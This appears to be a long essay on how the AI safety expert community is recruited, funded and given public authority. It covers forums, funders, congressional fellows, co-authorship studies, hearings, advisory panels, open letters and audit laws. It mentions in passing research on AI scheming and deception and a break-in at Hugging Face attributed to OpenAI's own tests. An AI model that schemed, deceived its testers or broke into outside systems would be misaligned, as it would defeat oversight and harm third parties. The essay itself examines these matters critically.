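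A mass departure would also change what outsiders can learn from the people who remain. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers are very worried, and 30 of those 40 resign. The share of very worried researchers would drop from 40% to 14%, although nobody had changed their mind and the technology was as dangerous as before. A journalist who then surveyed the staff might conclude that the experts had become less worried. The 30 who left could speak more freely, but their knowledge of the company's models would soon be out of date.

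Joe Benton sought a middle route when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. His move will strengthen the suspicion that evaluators and companies are too close, but few people outside the companies know how to do evaluations, and most of those who do learned inside one. Researchers who take this route give up future shares and keep some of an insider's view, though the company they examine can still decide how much of the evidence they may publish.

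## Studies of how advocacy organisations and funders build expert communities

When Benton left Anthropic for METR, he stayed in the same small community. AI companies, evaluators and policy institutes hire many people who came to the subject through the same web forums, career advisers and grants. Supporters call the deliberate effort to recruit more such people field-building. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in the online journal First Monday, examines how this effort works.

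### What Ahmed and colleagues studied

An epistemic culture is the habits, tools, institutions and personal ties through which a group of specialists comes to know things. The idea comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge teams and spent years studying the errors of their own detectors, while the biologists worked at small benches and varied an experiment until it succeeded. Both did good science, so saying that AI safety has an epistemic culture is not a criticism.

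Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Its members share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues picked out four activities through which the community recruits people and produces knowledge, and described how each one works.

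One way advocacy organisations and funders build expert communities is through career advice and web forums. On a forum, a student can read long arguments about AI, debate them with others and earn a reputation. A careers adviser can then help a student who is worried about AI plan what to study and where to apply.

The second activity is forecasting. Members publish estimates of when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to end badly, and anyone who believes the date is close has a reason to change career now. According to the notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed thinks the community is propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

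Research papers turn general fears about AI into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. Researchers often post these papers on the AI safety community's forums, where many readers already accept the premises.

The last activity is running prize competitions, which show outsiders what questions a funder cares about. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, 2022) offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. The money was to come from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt that autumn. Beckstead, who had resigned along with the rest of the fund's team, told entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid and suggested they save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. A closed community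 would be unlikely to offer outsiders up to $1.5 million to challenge its assumptions, although the fund still chose the questions.

Bankman-Fried's money prompted the study. In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said she had long noticed a tight cluster of people with these ideas at AI events and wanted to see what a sudden influx of money would do for them. Some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to spend a term on research instead of teaching. Ahmed thought such professors often saw the money as just another grant and did not ask what project it supported.

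### What a study like this can establish

Readers can confirm that the mechanisms exist and connect by following the links from a forum to a careers page to a grant application. But Ahmed and colleagues did not sample AI safety experts and ask how each became one, so the study does not show what share of them took this route. It also does not show whether the forums changed anyone's mind, because people who already fear AI may look for places where others do too. Even if the forums did persuade people, that would not show whether their beliefs about AI are true.

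Ahmed and colleagues say they did not examine rival communities in depth, so readers cannot tell which of the practices are specific to AI safety. Economists, for example, also have forums, prizes and career advisers.

The critics also belong to a community. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The study appeared in a special issue co-edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Metcalf said they had wanted a "supportive" review process because earlier reviewers had objected to papers that named power as a problem. AI safety researchers similarly say they publish on their own forums because established reviewers did not take their subject seriously.

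### From newcomer to cited expert

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds AI safety forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums. The organisations such a student would meet are real, and much of their work is public.

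Newcomers to the forums earn standing by writing. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to gain admission, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer. An unknown 20-year-old can therefore outrank a professor there. This helps talented people without credentials, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much expertise a member's standing reflects.

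Career advice often comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism in Oxford in 2011. It publishes guides and job listings, gives free individual advice and runs a podcast on which researchers explain their ideas at length. Appearing on the podcast is a step towards public authority. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises 80,000 Hours for featuring researchers and academics far more readily than people who start organisations. If so, the podcast's listeners get a skewed idea of who does the work, though a preference for researchers is reasonable in a programme about ideas.

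Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The recipients include nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Smaller grants pay people to change careers. In a forum discussion started by guneyulasturker, one participant describes applying for money to found an organisation in the neighbouring field of AI welfare. The participant got a career-transition grant instead, then contract work through "semi-random networking", and then a job. A university department would, at least formally, have advertised a post and compared applicants.

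A fellowship or a research training programme can then give the newcomer a mentor and an institutional affiliation. Newcomers go on to posts at evaluators, think tanks and government bodies. According to Transformer, METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The institutions are closely connected, but Christiano's rise to a government post may owe as much to his technical work as to these connections.

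By the time a journalist calls, the newcomer has a title such as "research fellow" at an institute. Newspaper readers see the title but not how the newcomer got it, and may think the institute is something like a university department.

Small preferences at each step can add up. Suppose 1,000 newcomers think an AI catastrophe likely and another 1,000, equally able, doubt it. At each of five steps, half of the worried people continue but only 40% of the doubters do. About 31 worried people and 10 doubters reach the end, so worried people make up three quarters of the resulting experts, up from half of the newcomers. The doubters may have left because they found other work more interesting, without anyone lying, excluding others or changing their mind.

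The same pattern would appear for a better reason if the steps also select people who know more, and knowing more makes people worried. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need to test what newcomers know and believe at the start, then follow them for several years, including those who leave.

Some insiders think the recruiting has gone too far. *Now What?*, an essay on LessWrong, refers to the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that a newcomer who recruits two similar people has doubled their own impact. It points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. Guneyulasturker reports a nearly opposite complaint, that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for its other jobs.

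### The Horizon fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. When Horizon was a year old, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported that most of the early fellows came from AI or biotechnology. Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

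*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda, and that this could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

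Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing system that only a few rich companies could satisfy. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeats her argument from a Politico interview. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

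Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. The separation was therefore recent when Politico reported on it.

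Both replies may be accurate and still not answer Stretton. A programme that recruits people interested in AI policy will attract many who already worry about AI, so it can produce a group with similar views without an ideological test. A fellow can also shape a bill just by being the only person in the office who understands the subject, as one would expect from Haas's work on epistemic communities.

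Politico documented where the fellows worked but did not show that they changed a law. To show influence, a reporter would need to compare drafts from before and after a fellow arrived, or compare offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not. Members of Congress also chose to accept the help, and they have few technical staff of their own.

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the Politico article in a Fortune newsletter as showing Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence". Open Philanthropy listed grants to Horizon on its website, so "covertly" is too strong if it means that the funding was secret. Still, a lobbyist or constituent meeting a Senate aide would have had no particular reason to check the website.

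Estimates of the spending vary. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. If a fellow costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for 100 fellows, several times the number Politico described. His figure may include other programmes and overheads, or it may be too high.

In December 2023 Politico reported that the technology companies Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society.

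### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested whether AI safety researchers seldom write papers with people who study AI's present harms, as would be expected if the field were as closed as its critics think. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then linked authors who had written a paper together in a network, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

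They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same field. For safety researchers alone, 73.5% of links were to other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers the figure was 68.2%. (The overall percentage is higher because a link between the fields counts against both of them but only once in the total.) These numbers imply that about 51% of links would have stayed within one field if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The researchers did favour co-authors from their own field, but the gap to explain is between 51% and 83%, which is smaller than the 83.1% figure alone suggests.

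The divide also looks less complete when people who work on both subjects are included. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% used keywords from both fields. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes these authors or assigns each of them to a side. A single keyword from the other field was enough to label an author "mixed", so many of them may lean heavily one way. Even so, "mixed" was the most common label among people who had published more than once.

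Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors, about 45 people, lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of these paths. Prolific authors connect people in most co-authorship networks, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The study's measure of distance is better evidence. It found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

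Researchers can read and cite work by people they never write with, but Roytburg and Miller did not measure citations. They chose co-authorship because it records active collaboration, whereas a citation may be praise, criticism or a formality.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) compared research on AI safety and AI ethics by using a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers (6.0% in 2025). Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

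*Whose Safety?* openly argues that AI safety perpetuates anti-Black racism, and some of its definitions favour that conclusion. Silva classified most papers on social bias in language models as ethics, which removed them from the safety group. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, although a catastrophe would kill them. Silva acknowledges the first problem and adds measures that do not depend on the labels. One that is hard to explain away concerns papers finding that filters meant to make models less toxic work badly for speakers of African American English. These papers almost always describe the problem as bias, even though a safety measure caused the harm.

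Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming and deception, or methods for controlling AI systems that may not cooperate. Another 761 were about interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model. Interpretability research may also help prevent a catastrophe, so the figure of 28 understates how many authors worry about one. But it suggests that the specific dangers in public warnings have had much less scrutiny at the major conferences than the rest of the field's work.

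### The insularity debate

Transformer's essay explains where that other work appears. AI safety researchers, it argues, built "a parallel universe for knowledge creation", with its own training, funding and publishing. (The essay discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this is a criticism of the field that the field's largest donor helped pay for.)

One of the main concerns in these studies is dependence on a few donors. A biologist whose proposal fails at one public agency can try another, but an AI safety researcher has fewer options because federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Funders' tastes can then become the field's priorities. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. The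 academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a lighter account of the attraction in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Donors can affect who campaigns as well as who does research. A commenter on the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* relayed a claim by the campaigner Holly Elmore that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause, because they could lose influence by doing so. If she is right, the experts available to journalists in 2023 were disproportionately people who wanted to work with AI companies.

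Critics also think the field shares assumptions that nobody inside it examines. One commenter in guneyulasturker's discussion, who points readers to the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, calls it close to dogma that any sufficiently capable system will behave like an animal with drives of its own. The commenter argues that animals evolved to survive and reproduce, whereas engineers could organise intelligence quite differently. This objection is substantial because many arguments for loss of control begin with a system that pursues goals.

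A second example concerns scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people testing it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming to 1970s studies in which psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. Those psychologists wanted the result, knew their animals well and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues warned that a small group of overlapping authors who already expected dangerous AI could make the same mistake. The warning came from people inside the field who take the risk seriously, several of whom worked at the British government's AI safety institute.

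The field contains serious disagreement. The LessWrong post *aog's Shortform* describes two influential clusters. One includes Yudkowsky's institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and concentrates on practical safety techniques for the systems companies are building. The two clusters give governments conflicting advice, but they agree that extremely capable AI is likely and could be catastrophic, which is the assumption outsiders most want tested.

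### Peer review and the universities' part in it

Some AI safety researchers outside universities avoid the usual conferences, where outsiders would review their work. In 2023 David Krueger, a computer scientist now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons they gave: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, since reviewers are useful partly because they are people the author would not have chosen.

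A better excuse for skipping peer review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked academics have ChatGPT do it for them. Detailed criticism on a forum within two days may catch more errors than a tired reviewer does after three months. But a forum cannot supply a reader who rejects a paper's premises and whose objections the writer has to answer anyway.

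In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reviewed ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still include none about 11% of the time. Navaie also judged the papers alone while proposing a code of practice to fix the problem, so a second reader would make the finding more convincing.

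Defenders answer that universities ignored the subject when academic support was needed. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their attitude to the suspicion people have of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A person who believed in 2010 that AI could be catastrophic had few professors to study with and few journals likely to accept a paper on it, so building separate institutions was a sensible response.

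This explains the separation in 2010 better than it explains the separation today. Saphra also said that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among students, and Silva's count shows that the big conferences accept hundreds of safety papers. Researchers in some older disciplines still feel ignored. Specialists in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, told Transformer that newcomers to interpretability skip the established conferences and then rediscover existing methods. That wastes work, and outsiders may hear someone with no training in a field present one of its old ideas as a discovery.

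### Disclosure and the charge of secret coordination

A philosopher asked Ahmed whether AI safety had a culture of disclosing its funding, as tobacco research now does. Ahmed told Hendrix in an interview that she had found the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She gave no examples, and advice from forum users does not show what their organisations did. The practice would matter if organisations followed it, because connected experts would appear to support a claim independently.

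The usual reply is that the funding is public. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, and both Transformer and Justen disclose their links to it. These disclosures don't cover the friendships, shared houses and marriages that Transformer found to be common among researchers in Berkeley and San Francisco. It would be hard to write a rule requiring people to declare such relationships, and marriages between colleagues also occur in academia.

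The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it considers internet censorship, presents the connections as more deliberate. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it describes a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover the danger, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power.

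Several of these links exist. Donors fund AI journalism, and Gyges traced some of METR's money to investors in Anthropic. Other parts of the article don't fit the record well. METR has often criticised Anthropic, and the break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, not from a safety organisation. The article also relies heavily on association. It criticises METR because the group's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI progress correctly.

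The article's longest example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account short of a ban, such as delaying his posts. Two years later he advised an OpenAI programme that gave ten grants for experiments in public participation. The article treats this as evidence that people who policed speech are now taking over AI. One adviser to a small grant programme is weak evidence for that, and whether his Facebook proposals were wrong has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. The list of connections is still useful to readers who check each one and disregard the motives the article attributes to the people involved.

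### Rival networks

Many groups besides the AI safety community organise in this way. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes how AI researchers of many kinds gained influence through conferences, open letters and new research centres. A meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015 promoted safe and beneficial AI, and several thousand researchers signed the principles from a second meeting at Asilomar, California, in 2017. More than a dozen other sets of principles followed, and researchers contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies. New centres from this period included Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on safety, and the AI Now Institute, where Ahmed later worked.

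Critics of AI safety also have funders and fellowships. Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on a fellowship from a group called Black in AI Safety & Ethics. DAIR's starting money, however, was less than a fiftieth of what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI since January 2024.

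Companies have much more money than either side, and the scientists they fund also tend to cite each other. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the acknowledgements to identify who had funded each one. The industry-funded share peaked at 11% in 2020. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more often than they cited other work, though only by about 2%. The citations need not reflect favouritism, because companies may choose to fund better research or supply more computing power.

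The networks of AI companies and AI safety donors may soon be harder to tell apart. According to *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimates that each owns just over 1.8% of the company. Together the pledges come to about a tenth of Anthropic, or about $175 billion at the roughly $1.75 trillion value the Associated Press gave after the company's first day of trading. Most of that may go to other causes, but if 1% went to AI safety, it would be $1.75 billion, more than eight times what Coefficient Giving has spent on the field since January 2024. Researchers who want to depend less on one donor would then have a new source of money, but it would come from the founders of a company whose claims they are supposed to check.

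## Records of who is quoted, called to testify and appointed

A research fellow at a donor-funded institute becomes a public authority when journalists quote them, legislators invite them to a hearing or governments appoint them to a panel. Most of these choices are public, so anyone can count them. A count shows who was chosen, but the reasons usually stay in the private correspondence of reporters and committee clerks.

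### Sources in the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) is the most useful count of sources, though it is eight years old. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues collected 760 articles on AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018, and recorded where each source worked. People from industry made up 33% of the sources and academics about 17%. Government sources were about a sixth as common as industry ones, or 5 to 6% of the total.

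A follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019), tracked news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small number of them received most of the attention. Because the sample included only highly cited academics, it could not have picked up a safety researcher who published mainly on web forums.

Both studies came out before ChatGPT and before extinction campaigners appeared regularly in the news. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so the current shares for companies, academics, officials and campaigners are unknown. Recent research has concentrated on tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared AI news across world regions and found that North American coverage puts unusual weight on cautionary values. The difference shrank considerably after accounting for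 how negative the articles were, and North American news was also more negative in articles that were not mainly about AI. Alarming AI stories in the American press therefore don't show that reporters there chose unusually frightened experts, because the same experts might sound calmer in another region's papers.

A new count would need rules for classifying sources. Bengio could go under academia, nonprofits or government. Former employees are even harder to classify. If a coder files Coxon under "industry" because of his last job, companies will seem to have dominated the news in the week he resigned, although the news was largely about his criticism of them. The results would also depend on whether the coder counts people or words. A count of people would give a chief executive quoted for six paragraphs the same weight as a professor quoted for one sentence.

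David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC he would give media reporting on AI about two out of ten, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He complained that journalists treat AI as a single entity. Journalists who do so will probably also treat AI experts as interchangeable and, for example, ask someone who builds models about employment law. Counts of sources by employer cannot show this mistake, because they record where a source works and not whether the source could answer the question.

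### Witnesses before legislatures

There is no good published count, by employer or background, of witnesses who testify about AI in the US Congress. *Congressional Witnesses*, an unofficial online database, lists 3,569 people with their titles and employers but does not sort them by subject. To count AI witnesses from it, someone would first have to decide which hearings were about AI, now that the subject comes up in hearings on banking, defence and schools.

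Who is called to testify depends heavily on what a hearing's organisers want to discuss. In May 2023 a Senate judiciary subcommittee heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the sceptic Gary Marcus. Two months later the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of whom take catastrophic risk seriously. In January 2026 a House science subcommittee heard only one witness on the administration's AI plan, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, whose office had helped write the plan.

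Party control also affects who testifies. The majority party on a U.S. House committee picks most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually gets one. The House record of an AI hearing in the 2023–24 Congress lists Kate Goodloe and Ross Nodurft, who both worked for technology trade groups, and Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard. Only Chowdhury is labeled "Minority Witness". A change in party control of the House can therefore change the balance of testimony even if experts have learned nothing new.

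Public hearings are also a small part of how legislators get advice, so even a complete list of witnesses would miss most of it. Between May and early August 2023, almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives appeared at hearings and briefings on AI, while hundreds of meetings took place in private, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023).

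That September the Senate's leaders held a closed forum on AI with the heads of the biggest technology companies. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* complained that only three of the people attending were researchers, ethicists or advocates: Deborah Raji, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so counting him as industry would reduce the total to two, while counting the trade unionists and civil rights leaders in the room as advocates would make it much larger. The Senate held eight more forums with a wider range of guests, so the first is a poor sample of whom senators heard that autumn.

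Britain's Parliament publishes the names and posts of people who testify, but nobody seems to have counted the AI witnesses by employer. The House of Lords committee that studied large language models in 2023 and 2024 heard 41 witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. British committees accept written submissions from anyone, so the written record partly reflects who had the time and staff to write one. A trade association can reply to every inquiry more easily than a busy lecturer can.

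Even a complete count would not show why each person was chosen. A committee might invite a researcher because she understands the models, because she agrees with the chair, or because a better-known person was unavailable, and the transcript would look the same. Committee staff, who may include the placed fellows described earlier, usually draw up the list and do not publish the names they rejected. Judging whether they chose well would require those names and a later check of which witnesses had been right.

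### How three official panels choose their members

Governments have been more explicit about who qualifies when they appoint standing panels. Three such panels now advise on AI, and their rules differ most on whether people who work for AI companies may join.

| Panel | Who chooses | Required qualifications | Conflicts of interest | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser | Left to each nominating body | The report prints affiliations, not shareholdings | Bengio as chair, with about 100 contributing experts |
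| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes names after an open call; the General Assembly appoints | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, with balance by region and sex | Members disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts | 40 people for three years |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | The European Commission selects from applicants | Scientific or technical expertise in AI, and independence from every AI provider | Members publish a declaration of interests | Up to 60 people, mostly from European countries |

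Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the writing team led by its chair, Bengio, has the final say over the text, so a government that nominates a sympathetic adviser still cannot remove a paragraph. This makes the choice of chair important. Bengio had already signed public warnings about AI when Britain appointed him, and readers who distrust those warnings may also distrust the report, although it covers disagreements among experts at length.

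More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 seats on the UN panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China have two members each, although they develop nearly all the most capable models. This limit suits a panel meant mainly to produce findings that 193 governments will accept better than one meant to gather the people who know most about frontier models. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it on the ground that the UN was exceeding its mandate, not that the members were unqualified.

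The UN panel includes Bengio, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind. The EU's independence rule for its own panel would exclude Barral. The rule guards against an obvious bias, but it also shuts out most of the people who have recently trained a large model. The EU has a stronger reason than the UN to be strict, because its panel can do more than write reports. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office, which may lead the Commission to demand documents from the company or evaluate the model.

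Because Bengio sits on two of the panels, a warning that appears in both the UN panel's work and the International AI Safety Report should count for less than two independent warnings.

### What a signature shows

Experts can put themselves forward as authorities by signing public statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement, with more than 350 signatories, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers listed famous names first and sorted signatories into AI scientists and "other notable figures", which made it easy to see that Hinton and Bengio agreed with the heads of three rival companies.

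The sentence was short because a longer text would have given each signatory more to object to. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it, because both might want governments to work on the problem. The list therefore established that concern about extinction was respectable among leading scientists and executives, which many people had doubted, but it could not show how likely extinction was or what the signatories wanted anyone to do.

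It also didn't show how many people had been asked to sign. If the organisers had asked 400 people, 350 signatures would mean that nearly all of them agreed, but if they had asked 10,000, it would mean that very few did. People who decline such an invitation seldom say so publicly, and others who didn't sign may never have been asked. A list of signatures also leaves out prominent scientists who disagree, such as LeCun.

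Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had struggled to verify the signatories of its open letter, which asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Anyone could sign through a web form. The name of Xi Jinping, China's president, soon appeared on the list, as did LeCun's, though he had not signed. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checking, and told readers that it had directly verified those near the top. This was a sensible fix, because journalists were quoting the names near the top, but the total, which eventually passed 30,000, was still much less reliable than the first few dozen names.

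Later statements asked for more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they would never allow. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, as did over 70 organisations. The call suggested examples of red lines but left the choice to governments, which again made it easier to sign.

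A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and more than 100,000 members of the public. Bannon and Prince Harry have no special knowledge of AI, but their signatures showed that the proposal appealed to people who agree on little else, which may matter more to politicians than another professor's signature.

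The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk but not the call for a ban on superintelligence. A chief executive can say that a risk deserves attention without giving up much, but a ban would end the company's main project. They would have stayed away whether or not they thought a ban was wise, so it is hard to infer their views from their absence.

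The statement also makes expert opinion a condition of lifting the ban without specifying which experts. If "scientific consensus" meant agreement among machine-learning researchers, most of the people counted would work for companies that wanted to proceed. Many AI safety researchers, on the other hand, would have entered the field because they were already worried. The two groups might disagree for decades.

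### Who may audit an AI company

A company risks more when the law gives an outside expert the right to read its files than when a newspaper quotes the wrong expert about it, so legislators have begun to define who qualifies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates are calling for independent assessment, with proposals coming from the states, Congress and AI companies.

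Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI that requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An early version was so vague about the auditor's qualifications that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said in committee that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments the following week clarified who could do the audits, and that Anthropic was among those whose requests and recommendations shaped the amendments. The senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Curran later became a co-sponsor.

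From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

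Under the act, an auditor's expertise depends on the people it hires, but the act does not define what makes their knowledge sufficient. A large accounting firm that hired three former Anthropic researchers would have a good claim to qualify, while a gifted independent researcher who had never employed anyone might not. No state board examines candidates or keeps a register of approved firms, so in practice the company will be the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

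The ban on financial interests also applies only to the company and the auditing firm. If one of the firm's staff still owns shares in the company, or used to work there, the act relies mainly on disclosure. The report must list the personnel involved, any conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them. The company also chooses its auditor each year. A firm paid $2 million for an audit could not lawfully lose that fee over a harsh report, but it could lose the next year's contract.

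However, the auditor has a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, whereas METR got access to Anthropic's data by permission. The company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises without taking notes, and it can redact the published report. The auditor must still explain its methods and what kinds of information it reviewed.

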